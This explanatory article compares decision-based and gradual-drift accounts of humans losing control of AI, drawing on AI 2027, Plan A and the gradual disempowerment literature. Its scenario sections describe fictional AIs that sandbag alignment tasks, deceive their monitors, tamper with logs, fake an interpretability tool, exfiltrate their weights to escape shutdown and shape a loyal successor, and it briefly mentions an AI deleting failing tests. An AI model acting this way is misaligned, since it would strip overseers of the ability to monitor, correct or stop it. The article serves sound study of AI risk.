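# Whether humans would lose control of AI through discrete decisions or incremental drift

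## What loss of control means, and what could be sudden or gradual about it

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does against their intentions. Researchers, AI companies and governments treat it as one of AI's main catastrophic risks, alongside deliberate misuse by criminals or hostile states. Nobody has yet recorded a full case. The evidence so far, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, concerns component abilities. Today's systems undermine controls in certain scenarios, but this falls some way short of showing that they could cause a full loss of control.

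People who take the risk seriously disagree about how humans would lose control of AI. Some imagine a single choice that goes wrong, such as a committee vote on whether to halt a dangerous model. Others imagine humans losing control gradually through thousands of ordinary acts, without anyone choosing to give it up. Still others expect a gradual loss followed by a sudden one. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people use the same words for different things.

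### The definition and its rivals

The definition above follows *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The paper describes a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" results that nobody wanted or intended. People prevent a harm before it starts, constrain it while it is under way and revert it afterwards. An operator who can still do any of these has some control left.

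Definitions differ most over whether people could get control back. The Singapore Consensus reserves the term for cases with "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), which compares definitions, notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily imply that a loss is irreversible. So a company that finds a way to shut down a runaway system after two days may have suffered a loss of control under the European definition but not under the Singapore one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets stricter conditions for what it calls permanent disempowerment, where people survive but no longer direct their civilization. It represents their effective influence at a given time as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (strong). To meet the definition, people's influence must fall to the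 bottom of that scale, and they must have permanently lost every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI does not qualify, and neither does a period of delegation that people could end. A gradual loss of influence could therefore meet the definition, while a sudden loss that people could reverse would not.

Control also depends on who holds it and at what level. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which people can have to different degrees. A company might lose control of a system in its own data centre while the state can still cut off the electricity. This definition is much wider than the Institute's. By this definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it, and such losses have existed for a long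 time. Under either definition, a claim that "humanity lost control" in a certain year is hard to assess until its author says whose control was lost, and over what.

Severity is a further complication. Stix and colleagues, of the research organization Apollo Research, plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by how much harm they would do and how hard it would be to interrupt that harm, and arrived at three grades: Deviation, which people can contain fairly easily; Bounded loss of control, which they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and Strict loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Bounded events fit the Institute's wording badly, because containing an event is a way of constraining it. The scheme also leaves out human disempowerment, the outcome that most worries people who write about gradual loss, because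 Stix and colleagues thought it too uncertain to place.

A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines loss of control loosely, including scenarios in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond its intended scope. If a single act of disobedience counts, every loss has a date and looks sudden, whereas nearly every loss will look gradual if we measure people's shrinking influence over the economy and the state. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal losses of control, traces a similar shift in the literature. Earlier work described a threshold that a system either crosses or does not, while later work recognizes that loss can build up through drift and dependency. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for the study called the term "poorly defined to date", which seems fair.

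### Some other terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended. It can occur without loss of control. A coding system that learns to delete failing tests so that its work appears to pass is misaligned, but if an engineer spots the deletion and restores the tests, nobody has lost control. Misalignment is also not strictly necessary for loss of control. Stix and colleagues argue that a "pure malfunction", a fault with no wrong aim behind it, could trigger a loss of control, and that such faults might still occur even if researchers solved alignment completely.

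A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A pause is a deliberate halt or delay in training, using or releasing a model. A lab may pause one of these without pausing the others, for example by withholding a model from the public while still using it internally. Internal deployment is a lab's use of a model for its own work, before or without public release.

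Delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person used to handle or check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes labs where AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do the work, other agents review it first, and human staff look at only a small subset of the activity. Delegating the review matters as much as delegating the work, but a count of tasks done by AI would leave out the review.

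### Four things that can be sudden or gradual

At least four different things about loss of control can be fast or slow, and their speeds can differ. Writers often use a single scale instead. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, lists speed as one dimension running from an instant to several years.

| What changes | Sudden form | Gradual form |
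|---|---|---|
| The growth of AI ability | One new model can do what no earlier model came close to doing | Each model is somewhat better than the last |
| The human choices | One vote, order or signature | Thousands of small grants of access and trust |
| The loss itself | Operators can stop the system on Tuesday and cannot on Wednesday | Skills, staff and alternatives dwindle over years |
| The moment people notice | A shock, perhaps long after the loss | Growing unease, perhaps well before it |

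The board of an imaginary electricity grid votes in the first year to let an AI system balance supply and demand, and to close the school that trains human controllers. The system works well, and its abilities never improve. The controllers retire one at a time, and by the twelfth year nobody is left who could run the grid by hand. The engineers discover this three years later, when the system starts cutting power to hospitals and they turn to the manual procedures. The decision took an afternoon and the discovery was sudden, but the loss of control took a decade, during which the AI's abilities did not change.

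The example can be changed so that the choices are many and small but the loss is sudden. Suppose there was no vote, and a hundred shift managers each handed over one more substation because the last handover had gone smoothly. Then one night a fault permanently locks out the remaining controllers.

Forecasters argue most about how AI's abilities will grow. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems began to speed up AI research. A sudden jump would leave people little time to respond, so an account of lost control that relies on one does not have to explain much about their behaviour afterwards. An account that relies on steady growth has to explain why people would keep deploying systems for years while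 trouble built up.

The common distinction between active and passive loss of control is easy to confuse with the one between sudden and gradual loss. In active loss, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains it, AI systems get round or oppose human oversight. In passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AI because of competition or strong trust. But an AI system could oppose its overseers patiently, over months, and losses without any hostile intent can be quick. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classes two cases as accidental loss: a society that depends on AI for so long that it forgets how to manage without it, and a group of AI systems that compete for resources so fast that they drain energy supplies or financial markets before anyone can step in.

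Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and they warn that organizations may lose meaningful control before they recognize the signs. These are separate predictions, because a gradual loss could also happen in plain view, which would be a very different problem.

### What counts as a decision

An event counts as a decision if it meets four conditions:

- there were options on the table;
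- someone had the authority to choose among them;
- that person or group chose at an identifiable moment;
- the outcome would have differed if they had chosen otherwise.

The first three come from the standard picture of policy-making, which Carol Weiss's *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) set out in order to question. In that picture, a problem comes up, and the authorized people meet at a particular time and place, weigh the options and pick one. They can pick leaving the situation as it is, so a vote against a pause also counts as a decision.

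Weiss and her colleagues interviewed 155 people in high-level posts at American mental health agencies, and many of them denied that they made decisions, even though their jobs carried considerable authority on paper. In trial interviews, the question about what they decided caused so much discomfort that the researchers reworded it. Weiss gives an example of how policy can form without a deliberate decision. A local programme with more applicants than places telephones a federal agency, and a member of staff offers off-the-cuff advice. Three more cities call, and staff repeat the advice. It soon becomes policy and rules out the alternatives, although nobody has listed the options or called a meeting.

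The fourth condition guards against the opposite error, which is mistaking a formality for a decision. In *Opening up Decision Making*, Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) take a decision to be a commitment to action, and they doubt that one can always be identified. They quote a General Motors executive who said, "I frequently don't know when a decision is made in General Motors." They also imagine a company whose board minutes record the choice to build a factory, although the owner had made up her mind on a visit to the site six months before. The board had the authority to decide, and its vote had a date, but if she would have built the factory whatever the directors said, the vote only recorded a decision she had already made at the site.

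This condition is also the hardest to check, because it concerns something that did not happen. If a lab's leaders vote to pause and a rival releases a similar model two months later, the vote was a decision about the lab's own model. Whether it was also a decision about control of AI in general depends on how much the two-month delay affected humans' ability to keep control.

Weiss mentions a case that falls between decision and drift, in which a town adopts strict environmental rules to protect its open spaces and coastline and in doing so keeps out poorer families. The council had options and authority, it voted on a particular date, and a different vote would have changed who could live there, so the event meets all four conditions. But no one was thinking about poorer families, and Weiss counts their exclusion among the decisions that merely happen as a side effect of others. Some of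 the disagreement over AI is probably of this kind, with one side counting a choice as a decision because of what it settled and the other discounting it because nobody meant to settle anything.

### Three views, and where they part

On the decision view, a few identifiable choices settle whether people keep control of AI. The usual example is the choice of whether to pause, as in the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. A deliberate decision to release a powerful autonomous system would be another.

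On the drift view, people lose control through many small steps of deployment, delegation and automation, none of them decisive on its own. The best-known version is gradual disempowerment, which *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes as an erosion of human influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI systems come to outperform human experts.

In the **erosion-and-trigger view**, slow erosion of control makes a sudden, unrecoverable failure possible. Stix and colleagues describe something close to it, a "state of vulnerability" in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once a catalyst occurs.

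All three allow that people make choices and that conditions change slowly. They part on these questions:

- How much work and authority has already passed to AI systems? If the answer is a great deal, a later vote to pause may be very costly to carry out.
- Are there people in a frontier lab who could actually stop a model, and would stopping it change what happens elsewhere? The decision view needs a yes to both, at least some of the time.
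- When warning signs appear and no disaster follows, do organizations tighten their rules or get used to the signs?
- Does the money and effort already spent on AI make it harder to stop, and is that a mistake on the part of those who spent it or a sensible response to their situation?
- Would people notice a slow loss while they could still do something about it? The drift view is a good deal weaker if they would.
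- Can steps that are each reasonable add up to a result that no reasonable person would have picked?
- Do governments change AI policy in small steps or in bursts?
- When is the last time at which anyone could still prevent the loss, and does that time differ between a lab, a government and everyone else?
- Would a safeguard built for a sudden failure do any good against a slow one, or the other way round?

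## The view that a few decisions settle the outcome

The decision view starts from the fact that there are only a handful of frontier labs, and that few people in each can start a training run, release a model or switch one off. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects power to become even more concentrated. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its best one to three models. That would leave about ten AI "minds" deciding almost everything. He added that nobody can currently choose what those minds value, because nobody has solved alignment.

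Large training runs and releases also have start dates. Before each one, someone has to set aside the chips or approve the release, and that person could say no.

The timing of these choices matters because one that would take an afternoon early on may be impossible a year later. Stopping an AI system while it has little power means losing some money and time. Once it runs a company's security, advises the directors and designs the next model, it may resist being stopped, and people may have to rely on information it supplied. A misaligned system that builds its own successor can also pass on its aims.

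A defender of this view can accept nearly everything the drift view says about small steps. Suppose staff hand a model ten thousand tasks, one at a time, and nobody ever decides that it should run the company. An order to shut the model down would still take back all ten thousand at once. The small steps have made a shutdown more disruptive, but they haven't settled whether people keep control. This is probably the best argument for the decision view, but it works only if people can still shut the model down when they have a reason to.

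Such a choice would settle whether humanity keeps what the philosopher Toby Ord calls its long-term potential, meaning the range of futures still open to it. His book *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of that potential. We can then think of the catastrophe as the moment when the good futures close off, even if people live on for years afterwards in a world they can no longer change. This gives the catastrophe a date, but it doesn't follow that anyone makes a decision on that date.

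### *AI 2027*, step by step

The best-known worked example is *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by the forecasters Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses each of its models to speed up research on the next. A Chinese company, DeepCent, stays a few months behind. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Some 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed, so each does about a year of human work every week.

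Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks, and could distinguish honest answers from honest-looking ones only within a narrow range of checkable claims. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats the rest of OpenBrain's written rules as an annoyance. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

By this time Agent-4 does a lot of work that people used to do. It carries out the research, which will include designing Agent-5, and has significant control over OpenBrain's daily operations. Copies of it also handle cybersecurity by watching the network for suspicious traffic, attacking the network to find weak points and patching what they find. An older model, Agent-3, checks every line of code and reports anything odd to humans, but Agent-4 is much cleverer and can make itself look good to Agent-3.

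The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. When Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they get better at some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity show it thinking about deception and AI takeover while it works on unrelated jobs. Researchers have also built deliberately misaligned models and found that their methods would not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. They write a memo, a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

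The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model that may be working against it. The safety team has already proposed going back to Agent-3 and having it design a more transparent system, even if it is weaker. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive because probes raise false alarms. They add that a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in secure data centres while Agent-3 monitors it. DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests extra safety training and better monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

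The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, which remove the warning signs and leave the fault in place.

| Date in the story | What happens | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 runs research and security; researchers circulate their memo | Go back to Agent-3 |
| October 2027 | The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Vote the other way |
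| November 2027 | OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally and grants it more autonomy | Withhold the autonomy, or accept China's offer of a pause |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 gains the trust of senior officials | Probably still "pull the plug" |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 has almost complete autonomy and has subverted its monitors | Nothing with a realistic chance |
| Mid-2030 | A successor AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Nothing |

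In November, Agent-5 offers to optimize power plants, develop products, lobby the government, help with defence research and conduct cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted and gives it much more autonomy in all these areas, but leaves the monitoring system in place. China, now desperate, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty, and the President turns them down because America is winning. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future.

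In the alternative ending, two of the ten committee members vote differently, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies until their lies contradict one another. It then has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down, and humans stay in control. The company, the AI and the evidence available before the vote are the same in both endings, so the committee's decision determines whether humans keep control.

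### How much the vote settles

The vote plays a smaller part in the story, though, than it first seems to. Nobody votes on whether Agent-4 should guard the network. Kokotajlo and colleagues call giving it that job "a natural choice", given how well it hacks and how badly China wants OpenBrain's secrets. Smaller handovers start much earlier. In a footnote on mid-2025, they predict that people will at first refuse to let AI agents buy things unsupervised, but that small automatic purchases will be normal within a few years. They also admit that "finishes training" has become "a bit of a misnomer", because OpenBrain's continual retraining blurs when training starts and ends.

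So by October the committee is ruling on a model that the project can hardly do without. The shutdown still works in the alternative ending, which means that in this story the earlier steps made stopping harder but not impossible. OpenBrain needs Agent-4's help to train the safer replacement, because humans could barely keep up on their own. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead.

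People also have chances to stop after the October vote. The committee could refuse Agent-5 its autonomy, the President could take the Chinese offer, and in December people could still probably switch the system off. But these later chances are worse, because Agent-5 controls what the committee sees. It builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which gives correct results in every test case and then falsely reports that the thoughts are harmless. A defender of the decision view could fairly reply that the October vote was still the best chance to stop, because it was the last time people chose with much reliable information.

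Ord's decisive moment in the story seems to come around the start of 2028, when good futures become impossible. No vote is taking place then, and most people die later, in mid-2030. Kokotajlo had argued in a 2020 essay that the point of no return can come well before an AI takes over.

The fork also depends on somebody catching Agent-4. In another footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that nobody would. They don't know how hard a leading company would look, how much expertise it would have, or how far out of its way the AI would need to go to shape its successor. Without the discovery there would be no memo, and so no leak, committee or vote, and OpenBrain would still deploy Agent-5 as an ordinary upgrade. Someone would approve the upgrade on a particular day and could have refused, so it would count as a decision, but nobody involved would know that control was at stake.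 It would be a decision only in the sense that Weiss's town council decided to keep out poorer families when it voted to protect open spaces.

Someone who holds the decision view could argue that the choice that mattered came earlier. One candidate is OpenBrain's decision to let its models reason in a form that humans cannot read, which it reverses in the alternative ending. This may well be right, but one can nearly always point to a still earlier choice. The claim that a *few* decisions settled the outcome means less as more of these choices have to be counted.

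### Whether the fork belongs to the world or to the story

*AI 2027* reached its two endings by different methods, which affects how much weight its fork deserves as evidence. The authors wrote the ending in which the race continues as a forecast, working forward from the present by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped the result and started again many times. They added the other ending afterwards because they wanted to show something more hopeful. For that one, they worked back from humans staying in control, asking what would most likely lead there from the same starting point. The matching 6–4 votes don't show that the authors thought the two endings equally likely.

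They don't recommend the hopeful branch as a plan either, although they think slowing down was the better choice. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called that branch a "terrifying path" because it relies on a company pausing alone at the last minute to solve alignment. A story with two endings has to divide somewhere, and a vote is a convenient place because it is quick to describe, easy to reverse, and makes the stakes immediately clear.

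But the fork isn't there only for convenience. The vote matters because OpenBrain has a lead it could give up, people can still shut Agent-4 down, and the leaders have had a warning. All three conditions could occur in the real world even if no company ever holds such a vote. The committee is invented, and how a real lab would reach the same choice is a separate question.

### A shutdown order that comes too late

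The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario from early 2026, changes two of these conditions. OpenBrain has two strong American rivals only a month behind it, and Agent-4 does not accept being shut down. The scenario came out of a research training programme, and the *AI 2027* team helped shape it.

Here Agent-4 expects that someone may catch it and plans for this. Since it does much of OpenBrain's cybersecurity work, it can let the next Chinese attempt to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) succeed, then cover the tracks. By early October 2027 DeepCent has a full copy without OpenBrain knowing. The memo leaks on 10 October. The President orders Agent-4 and a rival company's model to test each other for misalignment, but human scientists find the results ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs.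 The White House still concludes that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, and in late October the President orders OpenBrain to terminate every running copy.

DeepCent freezes its copies too, but Agent-4 has already sent its weights to crypto-mining farms and small data centres around the world. On 5 November it arranges for the weights to appear on public download sites and begins writing to political leaders in several dozen countries.

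This President does roughly what the worried researchers in *AI 2027* wanted, at the risk of losing the race to China, but still fails to contain Agent-4. The outcome depended on who guarded the network in September. The scenario is not evidence that a real AI would behave this way, since the AI's resistance is one of its premises. But it does show a gap in the best argument for the decision view, because a shutdown order can take ten thousand tasks back from a system only if the system has not already used one of them to escape.

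### *AI 2040: Plan A*

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, places the decision earlier and in a higher office. Kokotajlo and five co-authors published it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans at everything, from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that they want the transition to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

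In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from the same month, Kokotajlo describes five options a president might face in 2028 or 2029. The United States could race at full speed. It could give up a few months of its lead for safety, or do this while sabotaging Chinese AI. It could agree with China to shut AI development down. Or it could make the deal in Plan A, which would slow development, open research to public view, spread AI among many companies and countries, and allow both sides to undo the build-up of computing power if the deal failed.

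In the deal described in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. They then gradually raise a shared limit on AI ability, pausing in the mid-2030s at around the level of top human geniuses. Billions of these AIs work on alignment under heavy guard. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, people give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make policy. If it happened, this handover would be an exceptionally clear case of a discrete decision.

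The deal relies on few people controlling the means of building AI, and that may not last. Alexander points out that chips and algorithms improve every year. Once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anybody could be hiding one, and governments that don't trust each other can no longer make a deal. So the plan can work for a few decades at most.

Plan A also needs many later choices to go well. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo says the two countries would have to keep working together after signing a treaty. He compares the arrangement to American and Soviet cooperation in the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant touch. The authors estimate a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens, and Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The scenario is weak evidence of what governments will decide because,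 as Kokotajlo told Lawfare, it "assumes the government does what we recommend".

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) makes a related argument that Plan A explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's computing power but has almost no procedure for settling disputes before that point. It gives an example from Plan A's own scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine and American ones want to ban it, so the President telephones Xi Jinping, and the two bargain, threaten and yell until they agree on a ban for both countries. One of Plan A's authors replied that nations would have to "muddle through" case by case, and that this would still be a significant improvement on the present situation. He may be right, but then the deal would mostly provide further chances to decide, and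 whether people still had control in 2040 would depend on how a long series of such disputes turned out.

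## The view that control erodes without anyone deciding it

On the drift view, people lose control of AI while they go on buying, hiring, voting and investing much as they do now. There may never be a vote like the one in *AI 2027* or a deal like the one in Plan A. Two works set out most of the argument: *What failure looks like* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and the longer *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who later published a version for a leading machine-learning conference, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

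### Getting what people can measure

In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. But if they want to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, they can't rely on trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. They have to understand what they are doing. The same difference exists between lowering reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising people's reported satisfaction and helping them live well.

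Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search a vast number of strategies for ones that improve a given number. Organizations therefore give it proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want, but a proxy that works when optimized lightly can fail when optimized heavily. Suppose a city asks an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. At first the system sends patrols to the right streets, and burglaries fall. Later it finds that a longer reporting form also lowers the figure, by discouraging people from reporting, and costs less. Christiano expects law enforcement to end up hiding its failures and creating a false sense of security. He expects profit-seeking companies to end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and investors who want to do good to end up with advisers who merely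 convince them that they have.

For a while people can notice such failures and fix them. The city, for example, could survey households instead of counting forms. But as the systems grow more complex, designing better proxies becomes too hard for people, so they hand over that job too and set a measurable target for it. Eventually millions of automated systems resist any large reform because it would interfere with their simple goals.

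Christiano doubts there would be a moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense it and might push for reform, but without much idea of what to reform. Some states might slow down sharply, and would then fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree about whether things were going badly, because everyone would be getting richer for a time and the forces taking control away from them would look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying. He calls this "going out with a whimper". The second half of his essay describes a "bang", a sudden breakdown caused by influence-seeking AI systems.

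Christiano's essay offers reasoning but no data. He describes what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its user wants. An AI that was trying to help Bob think would not simply persuade him. The scenario also assumes that AI spreads widely through society before it becomes overwhelming, which he considers less likely the faster AI improves.

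### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues drop the first of these conditions, arguing that people could lose control without any AI seeking power. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in August 2025, their co-author David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, defended the view that this could happen even if every AI did exactly as it was told.

The argument depends on why institutions serve people. Part of the reason is explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, but institutions have also needed people to function. Factory owners need workers, who can strike. Governments need taxpayers, who earn more if they are healthy and educated, and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Religions and political ideas survive only if people hold them, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. A commenter on one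 of Kulveit's posts made a similar point about rulers, drawing on the book *The Dictator's Handbook*. A government whose revenue depends on skilled labour will fund schools, roads and maybe even hospitals, while one with rich gold deposits near its ports can do without them.

If AI does these jobs better or more cheaply, people are no longer needed to do them. In the economy, companies replace workers, who lose their wages. People can still choose what to buy, but they have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.

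A state that collects its revenue from automated industry has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. If it has also automated its police and army, it has less to fear from their anger. Elections could continue throughout, and politicians would still pass laws, but AI systems would advise on those laws, draft them and carry them out. Officials may start to treat human judgement as a source of delay or a security risk.

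In culture, AI systems write, compose and keep people company, and more of what people read and hear comes from them. They also pass ideas to one another, so an idea that is bad for people can spread without relying on healthy people to pass it on.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), a personal account of arguing about the paper, Kulveit describes people who expect each of these systems to correct the others. When he points out that automation may cost people their economic power, they reply that the state will redistribute income. When he explains why the state may stop responding to people, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will prevent that. When he gets to culture, they suggest that economics or government may have the answer. Each reply is reasonable by itself, but it relies on a system that is also losing its need for people. For example,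 people without wages would depend on the state for income at the same time as the state stopped needing them.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asked why the three systems, which serve people reasonably well today, wouldn't reinforce one another in continuing to do so. One author of the paper he was discussing replied that culture and the economy could just as easily go wrong together, especially if people came to believe that handing power to AI quickly was good. Davidson accepted that ordinary competition could push culture that way, but he thought "competitive pressure to hand off to misaligned AI" described the danger better. He has a point, because the links between the three systems explain why a loss of control would be hard to reverse but not why it would start.

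Another doubt is that modern economies already support many people who contribute little to them. In the discussion of Kulveit's post, someone replied that people who do contribute care about relatives who don't, and that societies have also, at times, killed people they considered a burden. A pensioner today may have children who work, vote and could go on strike, but no one would have such relatives if human work were no longer needed.

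### Why each firm delegates

The competition argument explains how humans could start to lose control of AI without anyone wanting it. In an example with made-up numbers, ten firms share a market, and each earns 100 a year while people make its main decisions. A firm that delegates these decisions to AI gains 20, because it cuts costs and responds faster. But each delegation also costs every firm in the market 5, including the one that delegates, perhaps because fewer people in the industry can now check what the AI systems are doing, so errors spread further.

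If *k* of the other firms have delegated, a firm that keeps people in charge earns 100 − 5*k*. If it delegates too, it earns 100 + 20 − 5(*k* + 1), or 115 − 5*k*.

| Other firms that delegate | Profit if this firm keeps people in charge | Profit if this firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 115 |
| 3 | 85 | 100 |
| 5 | 75 | 90 |
| 9 | 55 | 70 |

Delegating gives a firm 15 more in every row, so each firm delegates whatever the others do. They all end up with 70, when they could have had 100.

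Delegation looks like a success at first. The first firm to delegate raises its earnings to 115, while the other firms' earnings fall only to 95. Once a fifth firm delegates, all ten earn less than they did at the start, although the fifth did nothing the first four hadn't done. By then, any of the five that stopped delegating on its own would lose another 15.

Whether the firms are trapped depends on the size of the shared cost, *c*. A single firm gains by delegating as long as *c* is below 20, and the ten firms together lose when 10*c* is more than 20, so the trap exists only when *c* is between 2 and 20. Below 2, delegation makes everyone richer. The argument therefore doesn't prove that competition must end badly, and people can reasonably disagree about how large *c* is in a real industry. The problem is worse if the cost falls on the public instead, because the firms would then have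 no reason to want a way out.

A fine of more than 15 for delegating would keep all ten firms at 100, as would an agreement they could enforce.

### Whether aligned AI would warn people in time

Davidson thinks such agreements are likely if people solve alignment. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments that matter most, and he can't see how they would all lose power without noticing. They would have truthful AI advisers to tell them what was coming. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so they would be in an iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which players can punish anyone who cheats.

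Suppose the ten firms agree to keep people in charge, and that all of them will delegate permanently if they catch one cheating. The cheat gains 15 a year until the others notice, then loses 30 a year. If they notice after one year, the agreement holds as long as each firm values next year's profit at a third or more of this year's. If they take five years, that share must be about 80 per cent or more. So the agreement is much easier to keep when the firms are patient and can spot cheating quickly.

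Several replies to Davidson question these two conditions. Davidson himself says that before one country's AI could vouch for another's, it would have to inspect all of the other's training data and code, and the second country might refuse for fear of giving away secrets. On patience, a co-author of the paper imagined leaders accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. The co-author also said that parties who cooperate are left to haggle over how to split the gains. Another commenter asked why, if good advice is enough, political leaders so often listen to bad advisers now.

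Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view, and his scenario is more concrete than most accounts of gradual loss. In it, about twenty frontier labs in several rival blocs build AIs that don't seek power but don't fully serve their users' interests either. People get used to AI systems spending some resources on their own preferences. Those who object start fewer AI companies and lose influence. Labs stop offering AI that speaks frankly about the problem, because it makes them look bad. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use superintelligent systems that keep more than 99 per cent of the value for themselves. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He guesses that scenarios where everyone loses power even though people have solved alignment are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe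 from misaligned AI.

He expects concentration because some people would still own capital even if nobody earned wages. AI systems could invest it for them, and governments could tax any income the AIs earned at more than 50%. One of the paper's authors replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can own things in name without having any say over them. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which once collected money for kings to spend and now does so only in the King's name. A commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown. This is a good objection to the example, which fits a violent takeover at least as well as a gradual one, but it doesn't show that legal ownership would protect anyone.

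Kulveit doubts that an "aligned" AI would faithfully represent each individual person. The smarter an AI is, the more likely a powerful company or government built it, and weaker AIs would already have changed those institutions. In the replies to Davidson, one of the authors applied this to government. If the government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials end up rubber-stamping what it does. If it serves the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals.

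Part of this dispute is over what "aligned" means. The author who gave the tax example counts an AI as aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He concedes that an AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes would probably avoid the problem. Davidson would worry much less about gradual loss of control even if AI were aligned only in the weaker sense. He adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. He also argues that a slow problem leaves time to study it and respond, with AI's help.

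Davidson's objections are stronger against the claim that everyone would lose control than against the claim that most people would. If a few hundred owners of AI kept their power, some humans could still reverse what the systems did, but everyone else might not notice much difference.

### AI as a normal technology

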